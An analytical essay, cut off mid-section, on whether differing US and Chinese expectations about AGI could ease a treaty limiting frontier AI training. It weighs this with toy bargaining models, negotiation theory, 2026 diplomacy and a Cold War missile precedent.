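# Would Differing Expectations About AGI Make It Easier for Rival States to Limit Frontier AI?

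## What would be limited, and what it means to value AGI differently

A restraint agreement on artificial intelligence commits states to limiting the training of the most capable AI systems, the use of AI to design better AI, or both. The United States and China, whose companies build most such systems, have not made one. According to the US Treasury Secretary, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026 that humans must take part in any military decision made with AI. That understanding covers how armies use AI but does not limit its development, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included it.

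Some analysts nonetheless think a larger deal may be easier than it looks, because the two countries want different things from AI. Judging that claim requires defining a few terms and being precise about what "wanting different things" means.

### AGI, superintelligence and the frontier

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work, but there is no agreed precise definition. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers published by the research organisation RAND, each contributor chose a definition. Most chose something close to a system that does valuable tasks at or above the human level, over a general range, with a degree of autonomy. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks and colleagues set a higher bar. They require the versatility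 and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which they measure with the cognitive tests that psychologists use on people. They judged the systems of late 2025 narrower than an educated person overall but far better at some tasks. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects definitions of this kind, arguing that human thinking is not general.

Differing definitions of AGI matter for diplomacy because two officials can expect the same machines in the same year and still disagree about whether AGI is near. One may define AGI as a system that can do everything an educated adult can do, and the other as a system that can do most of the paid work people do on computers.

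Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field, and it is still hypothetical. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the word this modern sense in a 2014 book, according to Business Today's *What is ‘super intelligence’?*. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an executive order requiring federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) explains that the new term has, for now, the same legal meaning as the old one. That meaning, set out in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set, so it would include a film recommender. When Trump calls the United States the world leader in superintelligence, as VOA quotes him, his use of the word therefore does not in itself show a view on AI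 that surpasses people. Anyone reading official texts for evidence of what Washington believes has to allow for this change.

Developers train a modern AI model by running vast amounts of data through it on thousands of specialised chips and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until its output improves. Frontier training means the runs at or near the largest scale and highest capability of the day, so what counts as frontier changes over time. The usual measure of a run's size is the total number of calculations, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives a figure of roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP (four million billion billion) for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model. The paper contains the text of a model treaty and was written by researchers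 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence.

Finally, automated AI research means AI systems designing and improving their successors. People care about it because better systems could do better research, which would yield still better systems. Scher and colleagues think this loop could produce AI well beyond human ability within months or a few years, and they cite independent experts whose median dates for its start range from 2028 to 2033. A government could take the loop seriously even if it gave little weight to the idea of AGI.

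### What a deal could limit

The most obvious target is the size of training runs. A compute threshold sets a total number of calculations above which training needs permission or is illegal. Scher and colleagues would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, which DeepSeek-R1 already exceeded, so a strict deal of this kind would cap training runs well below the size that leading companies use now.

A threshold on training computation alone becomes less effective over time, because researchers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same number of calculations. Proposals of this kind therefore also restrict certain research into training methods, which is far harder to define than a threshold and harder to police. A threshold also does little unless inspectors can tell who is training what. Because frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, an agreement can cap the number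 of chips that anyone may gather outside monitored sites.

States could also limit the release of open-weight models. Once a company publishes a model's trained parameters, anyone can run and modify it, and nobody can recall the copies. A release limit would affect different people than a limit on giant training runs. Chinese companies have made open models a large part of how they reach users abroad, so Beijing might find a release limit more painful than a training limit even if it placed little value on AGI.

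Two governments could sign the same agreement for different reasons. The main reason Scher and colleagues give for a halt is that nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligent system reliably do what people intend, and a failure might be permanent. They point out that a halt would also serve governments that don't share this fear but worry about mass unemployment, terrorists with AI-designed pathogens, or capabilities that tempt a rival to strike first in a crisis.

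### Four beliefs that travel under one name

People who say that one country "values AGI" more than another are treating at least four beliefs as one: that AGI is likely and near, that reaching it would be decisive in the contest between states, that it is dangerous, and that the country's own side would get there first. None of these beliefs entails the others.

Expectations differ about how near AGI is. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who wrote one of the papers in the RAND collection, forecasts AI capable of most economically valuable computer-based tasks by 2027. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke reported in The Wire China in 2025 that most of China's influential policy advisers did not think AGI was imminent and saw present methods as a promising step that would probably not be enough. These doubts about timing do not settle what the advisers think about danger, and Ó hÉigeartaigh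 and Loke also found that Chinese specialists had a strong appetite for cooperation on AI risks, including with the United States.

The political scientist James Fearon, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, distinguishes AGI's strategic value from its dangers more sharply. He doubts that AGI would be decisive. A state using AGI to disarm a nuclear rival would have to destroy or block nearly every warhead on the first attempt, without a realistic test, while the rival could use decoys, randomise its movements and cut its systems off from outside networks. So even a country with a huge economic and conventional military lead from AGI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer. But Fearon worries that AGI could put biological, chemical and radiological weapons within reach of small groups and help them undermine social cohesion. A government that shared his view would see little to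 gain from a race and much to fear from its result. It might welcome limits that a government with no opinion on AGI would not bother to negotiate.

People who agree that AGI matters can also disagree about how fast to develop it. Sarah Kreps, in the same collection, thinks the main danger lies in the period before AGI arrives, when states guess at each other's progress and may guess wrong. She therefore thinks a faster and more open race could be more stable. Brundage worries that the race is making companies and countries cut corners on safety. Two governments that held these views would agree on the stakes but give their negotiators opposing instructions.

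Beliefs about who would reach AGI first separately affect whether a state wants a limit. A state that expects to lose a decisive race has a reason to want it called off, and one that expects to win has a reason to refuse. But a state that is behind may also think a halt would lock in its rival's lead. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) describes something like this. China's cyberspace regulator warned in 2025 that AI might make sudden leaps, acquire resources on its own and compete with people for control, yet the country's officials and engineers want to catch up with the American companies before they consider slowing down. Whether a halt preserves or erases a lead depends on where the limit is set. Scher and colleagues propose a low limit and list the loss of America's lead among its drawbacks.

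People disagree about the size of that lead, partly because they measure different things. Chinese researchers told Mint that they trail by months or more. Scher and colleagues guessed in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said in November 2026 that China was probably many years behind, but he was talking about making chips (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times).

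National leaders mix the four beliefs as freely as scholars do. In September 2026, Trump declared that "whoever wins AI, wins" (quoted in The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI*, 2026), and China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, called AI the main battleground of the rivalry with the United States. Both sound as if they consider AI decisive, but they were speaking of AI in general, which can be decisive through factories and armies even if AGI never arrives. Trump and Xi differ in how much they emphasize danger, with Trump calling the technology "almost completely good" and Xi saying that it must always stay under human control.

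Public statements are poor evidence of private belief, and many people within a state disagree. But belief is the right thing to study, even when it is mistaken. Karl Mueller, also in the RAND collection, argues that leaders who fear a rival is about to gain a disarming first strike through AGI may attack to prevent it, whether or not such a strike is technically possible. In bargaining, too, what a government will give up to secure a limit, or accept in return for agreeing to one, depends on what it thinks AGI would do.

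### Reservation prices and a second-hand desk

In this report, a convinced state thinks AGI is likely, near and decisive, and a doubtful state thinks it is unlikely, distant or not decisive. These states are hypothetical, and whether the United States and China fit the definitions is an open question. The definitions deliberately leave out how dangerous a state thinks AGI is and who it expects to win, so either kind of state may or may not fear AGI.

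The sale of a desk illustrates the remaining terms. A woman finds an old writing desk in her late uncle's flat and takes it for junk. Her reservation price, the least she would accept, is $100. A dealer recognises the maker, and his reservation price, the most he would pay, is $2,000. Any price between the two would leave both of them better off than no sale, so the bargaining range runs from $100 to $2,000. If she would accept no less than $2,500, there would be no bargaining range and no deal would be possible.

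The doubtful state is in the position of the desk's seller, and the convinced state is in the position of the dealer. The doubtful state would be selling a promise not to build something that it does not expect to be worth much. The convinced state could pay in cash, but would more likely use linkage, which means trading a concession on one issue, such as access to advanced chips, for a concession on another. If the doubtful state stops and the convinced state carries on, the deal is one-sided restraint, and the desk sale is a fair model of it.

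A mutual halt differs from the sale of the desk because both states must stop at the same limit. A state that expects little from AGI still needs little in return for stopping, but its low expectations don't reduce what the other state gives up, which is greatest if that state was sure of a large gain. The dealer also wants the desk in order to own it, whereas a state may want a limit because it fears what either side would build. Such a state might gladly stop its own work.

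### The claim to be tested

In the popular picture, American companies are racing to AGI while China applies AI across its industries. The journalist Qiu Bing (2026) presents this picture to Chinese readers in *同题异解* ("same question, different answers"), and Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as racing "along other axes of progress". Applied to bargaining, the picture implies that the United States values AGI more than China does. It may be wrong about either country, and it treats what American companies want as what the American government wants.

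If this is roughly right, does the difference in belief make a whole deal easier to reach, or only one half of it? The woman might have the desk valued next week and raise her price to $2,000. Would the chance of an agreement disappear in the same way if the doubtful state changed its mind, or would the two states then share a fear that makes agreement easier? If they settle inside the range, which of them gains, given that one may have misjudged the worth of what it is selling?

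## The view that a doubtful rival will accept limits cheaply

Scholars of negotiation have long argued that people with different expectations can both gain from a deal that makes use of the difference. Most negotiators look for common ground, and David Lax and James Sebenius, who write on deal-making, think this makes them miss gains that come from the parties' differences. When Egypt and Israel negotiated over the Sinai, no boundary line suited both. But Israel cared more about security and Egypt more about sovereignty, so they settled on a demilitarised zone under the Egyptian flag.

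Differing forecasts can serve the same purpose. Lax and Sebenius describe an owner selling a fast-growing electronics company to a buyer who doubts that the growth will last. They cannot agree on a price, but the buyer can pay a fixed sum now and more later if the company does well. Suppose, with invented figures, that he pays $30 million now and $10 million more if sales reach a target. The owner thinks the company has a 90% chance of reaching it, and the buyer thinks the chance is 20%. She values the offer at $39 million, he expects to pay $32 million, and neither has to change the other's forecast.

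Arrangements like this are contingent contracts. Harvard's Program on Negotiation gives an example in *Try a Contingent Contract if You Can't Agree on What Will Happen*. A builder promises to finish an extension in two months, but the customer doesn't believe him. She can offer a 5% bonus if he finishes on time and demand a 5% penalty if he is late. If he meant his promise, he should be glad to accept.

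In both cases each party takes the part of the deal that benefits it in the future it expects, and a restraint agreement can work the same way. The doubtful state would receive something useful whatever happens, such as chips or lower tariffs, in return for a promise that disadvantages it only if AGI proves decisive. The convinced state would get protection in the future it takes most seriously.

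States have sometimes sold things to other states that valued them more. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon points out that the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and that President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain in 1898 to avoid a war over it. He argues that payments and links to other issues can in principle make almost any dispute divisible. But he says leaders have found land harder to trade since the rise of nationalism, partly because of domestic politics. A government that sold its right to build the most advanced AI might face the same difficulty, even if it privately thought AGI was unlikely.

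### Disagreeing about the winner and disagreeing about the prize

Fearon's article also gives a reason to doubt that disagreement always helps. He set out to explain why states fight when both would do better to settle. In his basic example, two players have to divide $100. If they fail to agree, they can fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is then worth $30 to each player (half of $100, less $20), so its cost creates a bargaining range, from $31–$69 to $69–$31, in which both prefer any split to fighting.

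If both players feel sure of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no division of the $100 gives both of them that much. Disagreement prevents a deal here, whereas it made the sale of the company possible. The two players disagree about who would win a prize they both want, while the owner and the buyer disagree about how much there is to win. Washington and Beijing may disagree in both ways, so a model of their bargaining needs to include both.

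### When one state stops

The model that follows is an illustration. Its numbers are invented and do not estimate anything about the United States or China.

Let p be a state's estimate of the chance that the race produces a decisive prize. If it does, the winner gains V = 100 and the loser loses L = 100. Let w be the state's estimate of its own chance of winning if both race. The convinced state has p = 0.5 and w = 0.8, and the doubtful state has p = 0.05 and w = 0.2. Both therefore agree that the convinced state is ahead, and they disagree only about how likely a decisive prize is.

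If both states race, a state expects a payoff of p × [w × V − (1 − w) × L]. If it stops while its rival continues, it is certain to lose any prize there is, so it expects −p × L. Stopping alone therefore lowers its expected payoff by p × w × (V + L). If only its rival stops, it is certain to win any prize there is, which raises its expected payoff by p × (1 − w) × (V + L).

| | Convinced state | Doubtful state |
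|---|---|---|
| Chance of a decisive prize (p) | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Own chance of winning (w) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Cost of stopping alone | 80 | 2 |
| Worth of the rival stopping alone | 20 | 8 |

The doubtful state would stop for anything above 2, and the convinced state would pay up to 20 for it to do so. If they settled on 11, each would gain 9 by its own estimate. They could not agree on a payment for the convinced state to stop, because it would want 80 and the doubtful state would pay no more than 8.

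The doubtful state's optimism about winning narrows this range less than one might expect. If it gave itself a 90% chance of winning, its price would rise only to 9, because it thinks the prize probably doesn't exist. Larger or smaller stakes change both prices in proportion. Overconfidence in the convinced state is a greater obstacle to a deal. If that state put its own chance of winning at 99%, it would pay only 1 for its rival's restraint, less than the 2 the rival wants. The argument for a cheap deal therefore needs a convinced state that also worries about being overtaken. An American official who thinks China is many years behind, as Bessent has said of chipmaking, has little reason to pay for Chinese restraint.

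If the doubtful state comes to share its rival's estimate of p = 0.5, the least it would accept rises to 20, which is the most the convinced state would pay, so the range vanishes. Once the two agree about p and w, one-sided restraint only moves an expected 20 from one state to the other. If racing were expensive, a small range would remain because the state that stopped would save money, just as Fearon's players avoid the losses of a fight. But in the example, the whole range from 2 to 20 comes from disagreement.

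The model has so far left out the danger of a catastrophe. A one-sided deal leaves one state racing, so it reduces that danger only if the remaining state would be more careful without a rival close behind. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, wants the United States to keep a lead partly for this reason. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 book *Situational Awareness*, he suggests that a country with a lead could delay six months at a critical point to make sure its systems were safe, or move much of its computing power to safety research. Suppose a catastrophe would cost each state 500, and that paying the rival to stop would cut the chance of one from 20% to 10%, given that the technology works. The convinced state would then value the deal at another 0.5 × 0.1 × 500 = 25, and would pay up to 45.

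### When both must stop

Most proposals for limits on frontier AI, including the ban that Scher and colleagues drafted, would bind every party. To model a mutual halt, let r be the chance that the technology, if it works, ends in a catastrophe that costs each side D = 500. Racing rather than halting is then worth

p × [w × V − (1 − w) × L − r × D]

to a state. If the result is positive, somebody has to pay the state to halt. If it is negative, the state would itself pay to have the race called off.

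Suppose both states put r at 0.02. Racing is then worth 0.5 × (80 − 20 − 10) = 25 to the convinced state and 0.05 × (20 − 80 − 10) = −3.5 to the doubtful one. The doubtful state would like a halt because it expects to lose if the race matters. But it thinks the race so unlikely to matter that it would give up at most 3.5 to end it, and the convinced state would need at least 25 to stop, so they can't reach a deal.

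Doubt about AGI lowers what a state demands in return for limiting its own frontier AI, and it likewise lowers what the state would concede for limits on its rival. If only the doubtful state stops, the first effect applies alone, so the state needs fewer concessions to agree. If both stop, the second effect works against the first, because the doubtful state places less value on its rival's restraint. Doubt therefore directly reduces the concessions needed only in the one-sided deal.

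The convinced state's fear can still produce a mutual halt. Suppose it puts r at 0.2. Racing is now worth 0.5 × (80 − 20 − 100) = −20 to it, so it would gain 20 from a halt. The doubtful state would gain 3.5, so both would sign without any payment. Real halts also impose fixed losses, such as the burden of inspections and the useful systems they forbid. Suppose these losses are 1 for the convinced state and 6 for the doubtful state, which is plausible if the doubtful state is secretive or would lose more of the commercial uses it cares about. The doubtful state is then 2.5 worse off under a halt and needs at least that much in compensation, while the convinced state can offer up to 19.

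This deal requires very few concessions, partly because the doubtful state asks for so little. But the deal exists because the convinced state is frightened enough to stop its own work, and the doubtful state's indifference does nothing to frighten it. Anyone who cites Chinese indifference to AGI as the opening for a treaty that binds both countries is therefore relying on something else to frighten the United States.

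### Why a seller should ask what the buyer knows

The woman with the old desk has good reason to wonder why a dealer wants it so badly. Economists have made her worry precise. In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), Robert Aumann proved that if two people start from the same prior beliefs, and their estimates of an event's probability are common knowledge, those estimates must be equal. Common knowledge means that each person knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows hers, and so on without end. Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson explain in a passage on Econlib that another person's opinion summarizes everything that person knows, so learning it should move your own estimate until the two match.

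Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, considered risk-averse traders who had already made every exchange that could benefit them all, and who then received private information. They proved that such traders would never agree to trade on the new information. Each would infer that the other was offering only because of something the other knew.

This reasoning is a problem for a one-sided deal. In the model, two states that agree gain nothing from such a deal, so it depends on a disagreement that might not survive the negotiation. Suppose the convinced state offers 11 for a promise that the doubtful state thought was worth 2. The doubtful state concludes that American officials must have seen results that the companies have not published. If it raises its p from 0.05 to 0.3, it now values the promise at 0.3 × 0.2 × 200 = 12 and turns the offer down. A mutual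 halt that averts a catastrophe doesn't have this weakness, because averting the catastrophe would still be worth something after the two sides had shared everything they knew.

An informed party sometimes wants its offer to reveal what it knows. In *The Manager as Negotiator*, Lax and Sebenius tell the story of Les Winston, a metallurgist whose former employer, Ammetal, is suing him over a cheap way to make an alloy. Winston has since found a far better process, but Ammetal thinks he is bluffing. A friend advises him to offer Ammetal 60% of the revenue from his current process, more than the 50% it is demanding. The offer would make sense only if he was about to make that process obsolete, so Ammetal would have to believe him, drop its plans for a new factory and form a joint venture. By contrast, a convinced state that hopes to secure limits with small concessions benefits if its rival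 stays doubtful, so every generous offer works against it by revealing its conviction.

How much this matters depends on why the two states disagree. Fearon lists three reasons why governments might hold different expectations about a war. Leaders may be emotionally attached to a flattering view, the world may be so complicated that competent analysts reach different answers, or one side may have private information. He counts only private information as a rational ground, because his strict definition assumes that two rational people with the same evidence reach the same estimate. The disagreement about AGI seems to come largely from complexity. Chinese policy advisers can read most of the research that American executives read and still doubt that today's methods will be enough to reach AGI. Beijing would then learn little about the technology from an American offer, and would mainly learn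 that Americans believe what they say.

In that case the trade can go ahead, though the two sides cannot both be right about its value. Eliaz and Spiegler (2005), in *Speculative Contracts*, treat many ordinary contracts as bets between parties whose prior beliefs differ, for instance because one of them is too optimistic. But governments can't easily tell a difference in judgement from a difference in information. Companies test systems before they release them, and their own government may see the results first. Guhan Subramanian, a Harvard law and business professor cited by Harvard's Program on Negotiation, warns anyone considering a contingent contract that the other side may have information they lack. A doubtful state therefore has reason to ask for well over 2, since otherwise it would have given up more than it received if its doubt proved wrong.

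Negotiators can also miss an available trade. Laura Kray, Allan Lind and Leigh Thompson argue that people are most likely to reach a contingent agreement when they work together to explore thoroughly how to build on their differences. They expect this to happen less often when negotiators' concern for the relationship is out of balance with their concern about being held to account. American and Chinese officials who distrust each other and answer to suspicious superiors fit that description well.

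### A chance that might pass

If a deal is possible because the doubtful state asks for little in return, and that state may one day stop doubting, then its rival should seek the deal now. This inference is attractive, but most of the papers that support it stop short of drawing it.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke provide the first premise. In The Wire China they report no signs of a Chinese Manhattan Project for AGI, and note that the country's leaders have not made AGI a national priority. The leaders' long-term aim is economic development, which they hope to advance by spreading AI through industry. The two writers call China's interest in cooperating on risks an opportunity that the United States should take. They don't claim that Beijing would accept limits on training in return for little, or that the opportunity will close, though they write that China is not "presently" racing.

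The National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, agrees that Beijing has a strong preference for arms control on AI, but attributes this to an intention to cheat and to China's correct understanding that it is behind in several critical areas. In the model, a state's belief that it is behind explains such a preference as well as doubt does. A state that was fully convinced (p = 0.5) but gave itself only a 2% chance of winning (r = 0.02) would also accept 2 to stop alone. However, it would give up as much as 53 for a mutual halt, compared with 3.5 for the doubtful state.

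The premise that beliefs will converge has clearer support. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, forecasts that China's awareness of what AI can do will grow greatly in the coming years. Aschenbrenner expects Chinese leaders, like American ones, to take notice as AI companies' revenues rise sharply and AI systems begin to automate software engineering. He also thinks China could then catch up by building power stations for huge data centres faster than the United States and stealing the methods it lacked from poorly guarded American laboratories. China added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total.

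Aschenbrenner calls the hope for an international safety treaty "fanciful". He thinks two governments that believed in AGI enough to take its dangers seriously would also see that falling a few months behind could mean falling behind for good. Each would want to break out of any agreement and would fear that the other was about to. He compares the lead that superintelligence would bring with the technological lead of the American-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, when the coalition destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31 of its own.

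The model makes his argument more precise. Suppose two convinced states, each with p = 0.5, r = 0.02 and an even chance of winning an open race, have agreed to halt.

| What happens | Payoff to the state |
|---|---|
| Both keep the agreement | 0 |
| It breaks out in secret and wins | 45 |
| Its rival breaks out in secret and wins | −55 |
| Both race openly | −5 |

Both states prefer the halt to an open race. But each does better by breaking out if the other complies, and by racing if the other has broken out. Inspectors help only if they detect cheating early enough for the other state to catch up, which leaves the cheater in an open race, where it loses 5. Even then, breaking out is worthwhile for a state with more than one chance in ten of succeeding, so inspectors would have to catch nine attempts out of ten. For the doubtful state, a successful breakout would be worth only 4.5, so it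 has little reason to cheat while its doubt lasts. That may be the best argument for having such a state as a partner.

Political scientists have found the same problem in older conflicts. Robert Powell (2006) argues that large, rapid shifts in power can make bargaining break down and lead to war, because the side that expects to be much stronger soon cannot credibly promise not to use its strength. A secret run that produced superintelligence within months would be an extreme case of this.

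Aschenbrenner's argument depends heavily on two assumptions, one of which is the size of the prize. He thinks superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence, with sensors that find submarines, swarms of tiny drones that sabotage missiles, and better missile defences. The IAPS paper shares some of the doubts that Fearon raised in the RAND collection, and adds that drones sent to block the launchers would probably miss some, leaving perhaps dozens of warheads for a retaliatory strike. If the prize in the model is 20 instead of 100, a successful breakout is worth 5, and inspectors would need to catch only half of all attempts.

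The other assumption concerns fear. At r = 0.2, a state that broke out and won would gain 0.5 × (100 − 100) = 0, and at any higher estimate winning would leave it worse off. Aschenbrenner supposes that governments could be afraid enough to negotiate and still want to win. That is quite possible, but someone who expects superintelligence to escape its makers' control would say that such governments only half understand the danger.

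He wants the United States and its allies to secure their laboratories, keep a healthy lead, and use it to impose safety rules on everyone else, rather than hurry to make a deal while Beijing is doubtful. His model is the nuclear non-proliferation regime, in which, as he describes it, the United States offered help with peaceful uses of nuclear technology in return for restraint, backed by American military power. In that bargain, one side accepts limits in return for benefits, and a doubtful rival would ask for less in such a deal. Someone could therefore accept all his reasoning about China and still favour offering it benefits early in return for restraint.

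But the same reasoning makes an early deal less valuable. If two convinced states cannot keep a limit, a limit signed while one of them doubts will be at risk when the doubt ends. Renee Bowen, Malte Lammert and Aleksandr Levkun have modelled agreements that the parties join without knowing whom the terms favour. In their model, risky agreements always end, as disputes gradually reveal who the favoured party is. New evidence could similarly undermine a deal that rests on one side's disbelief in AGI, so the deal would need to have effects that outlast the disbelief. If the doubtful state had spent five years without building giant training clusters or gathering the engineers to run them, it would be further behind when it changed its mind and less likely to win a late race. A government that foresaw this would demand more in return for a long promise than for a short one.

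### The separate claim about a handful of laboratories

Another window argument often appears in the same discussions, and it does not depend on beliefs about AGI. Charlie Andrade, a student at the University of Kansas, states it directly in *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a runner-up in the China Focus blog's essay contest. He argues that American tariffs and export controls failed to pull companies out of China because too many firms had too many ways around them. China's share of direct American imports fell by eight percentage points between 2017 and 2024, but total imports kept rising as firms moved their sourcing to Vietnam, Mexico and Taiwan.

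He argues that frontier AI is different for now. He counts perhaps two dozen organisations at the frontier in the two countries, compared with 50,000 exporters in the trade dispute, and notes that governments can summon the heads of the laboratories by name. If Washington and Beijing wanted independent auditors to check every training run above a compute threshold, they would have to deal with about twenty companies. "A rule negotiated now will bind, whereas in five years, it may not," he writes.

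He argues persuasively that rules are easier to enforce when there are few laboratories. His evidence that their small number will soon matter less is weaker, and it concerns the use of AI more than its training. He points to open-weight models that anyone can run unobserved, to Chinese companies selling access to their models in South-East Asia and the Middle East, and to the Pentagon's ban on Anthropic's Claude after the company insisted on guarantees about military use. These trends would make it harder to control what people do with finished models, but they would not give new developers thousands of expensive chips, so a limit on the largest training runs might stay enforceable for longer than he fears.

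Andrade's argument also starts from a different picture of the two governments. He thinks they can cooperate on some shared risks, since neither gains from a catastrophic AI failure in the other's territory. If Beijing became convinced that AGI was near, it would demand more in return for one-sided restraint, so a negotiator who expects beliefs to converge has a reason to seek a large deal now. But the number of laboratories would stay the same, and Beijing's concern about accidents might well grow. Andrade instead wants the two governments to put off any grand bargain until they have a hotline for AI incidents in military command systems, common technical standards for measuring dangerous capabilities, and agreed pre-release tests for models.

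## The view that the convinced state is the obstacle

The arguments for hurrying assume that Beijing's consent is the harder to get and that Washington would sign if it could. In the model of a mutual halt, however, the convinced state, which expected to win, demanded far larger concessions for stopping than its doubtful rival would make. On this view, the doubtful state's signature is the easier one to get. China does have things that the United States wants, such as rare earths, but it would have to take AGI seriously before it traded them for a halt.

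### "The Chinese won't pause"

On 8 September 2026 Bessent, who leads the AI talks with China, said at a public event in Washington, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that wants the two governments to discuss slowing down, quoted him in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). He added that if China pulled away on AI, "then nothing else would matter", not even the defence budget. The remarks seemed aimed at Americans who object to data centres near their homes, according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. But they matched his comments in June, when he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI, as Seth (2026) reported in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*.

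Trump has given a different reason. When he met Xi at the White House in September, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Daily Jagran (2026) reported that on 19 November, at a summit in Shenzhen that Xi chaired, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI". Unlike Bessent's reason, Trump's would still apply if China offered to stop.

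Bessent's reason is also hard to reconcile with the view that China cares about applying AI but little about AGI. A government that expects nothing special from giant training runs would lose little by ending them, so if China will never stop, it must have some other reason.

The simplest explanation is that "pause" means different things. China would certainly refuse to stop putting AI into its factories, but a limit on frontier training need not require that. Chinese companies might also want large training runs so they can sell better products next year. Beijing's demands would then reflect the lost sales, and Washington could try to meet them. A deal would be harder if Beijing rejected any American proposal that seemed likely to keep China in second place. Victor Gao, vice-president of a Chinese think tank, said in September that China "will never allow any country in this world to achieve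 AI dominance", as quoted in NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*. He speaks for himself, and he was complaining mostly about American military uses. A halt that stopped both countries would also prevent American dominance, so his statement doesn't rule one out.

None of these explanations supports the claim that China won't pause on any terms. The claim would be strongest if Beijing were secretly as convinced of AGI as the most convinced people in California, but then the argument for an easy deal would fail too. The Center for American Progress notes that Bessent's remark was based on the assumption that China would not engage. It thinks Chinese cooperation might change the American position, but acknowledges that it might not.

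### Why a leader holds out

A state that is ahead can still favor arms control if the terms suit it. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes agreements meant to disarm, to make war less tempting, and to secure an advantage. A state seeking advantage asks for tighter limits on its rival than on itself, or for equal limits on the weapons in which its rival is stronger. Between the world wars, the United States and Britain held Japan's navy to 60% of the strength of their own. American policy on chips follows similar reasoning without a treaty. Bessent told a congressional committee in September 2026 that the United States had a "substantial lead" in advanced chips and that keeping them from other countries was very important, according to Yeni Safak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. A limit on frontier training would restrict the United States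 in the area where it is strongest.

The convinced state also has more to fear from cheating. Under the earlier breakout numbers, a convinced state would lose 55 from a rival's secret success, and a doubtful state would lose 5.5. So the convinced state will want more inspectors with access to more places, and a secretive partner that never saw much point in the halt will find the demand excessive. They could fail to agree even if both were sincere.

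Companies and investors give a leader further reasons to keep going. Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI, and American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Some of that money would pay off even if AI stopped improving, because existing models need data centres too, but much of it looks like a bet that the next models will be far more valuable. Aschenbrenner, who urged a trillion-dollar build-out to beat China, soon afterwards started a hedge fund that now manages over $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz have launched a political fund that raised more than $100 million to back candidates who favour AI and oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI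 superiority".

American companies have for years pointed to China when arguing against regulation at home. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting work in areas such as facial recognition would make the country fall behind its Chinese competitors. In 2024 Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before release. Visitors read that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The following year OpenAI mentioned China more than thirty times in its advice on the administration's AI plan, and cited the need to beat China as a reason to loosen copyright rules on training data.

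Transformer has its own ties in this dispute, because its main funder also paid for research groups that influenced Joe Biden's chip controls and has close links with Anthropic. Still, the dates support Transformer's account. Zuckerberg was defending facial recognition, which has nothing to do with AGI, so the argument would probably survive even if everyone in Washington lost interest in AGI. The argument is convenient for companies, but that doesn't make it false, because they can exaggerate a race that is partly real.

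The argument affects opinion in China as well. Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the White House published its plan, which opens by declaring a race for "global dominance". One Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules.

### The missiles that America would not limit

American decisions about nuclear missiles between 1969 and 1972 show what can happen when the state that is ahead refuses limits. Multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs, let one missile send several warheads to different targets. The United States first tested them in August 1968, before the Soviet Union had tested any. They added firepower cheaply and could overwhelm the missile defences that Moscow was building. They also gave an advantage to whoever fired first, because a few accurate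 missiles carrying many warheads could destroy a much larger number of missiles in their silos.

*Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) uses American archives to trace how Richard Nixon's administration kept multiple-warhead missiles (MIRVs). In April 1969 Senator Edward Brooke asked Nixon to propose an immediate moratorium on testing them. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, told Nixon that a moratorium would tie his hands. The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that it "implies trust, in this case of an unpredictable adversary".

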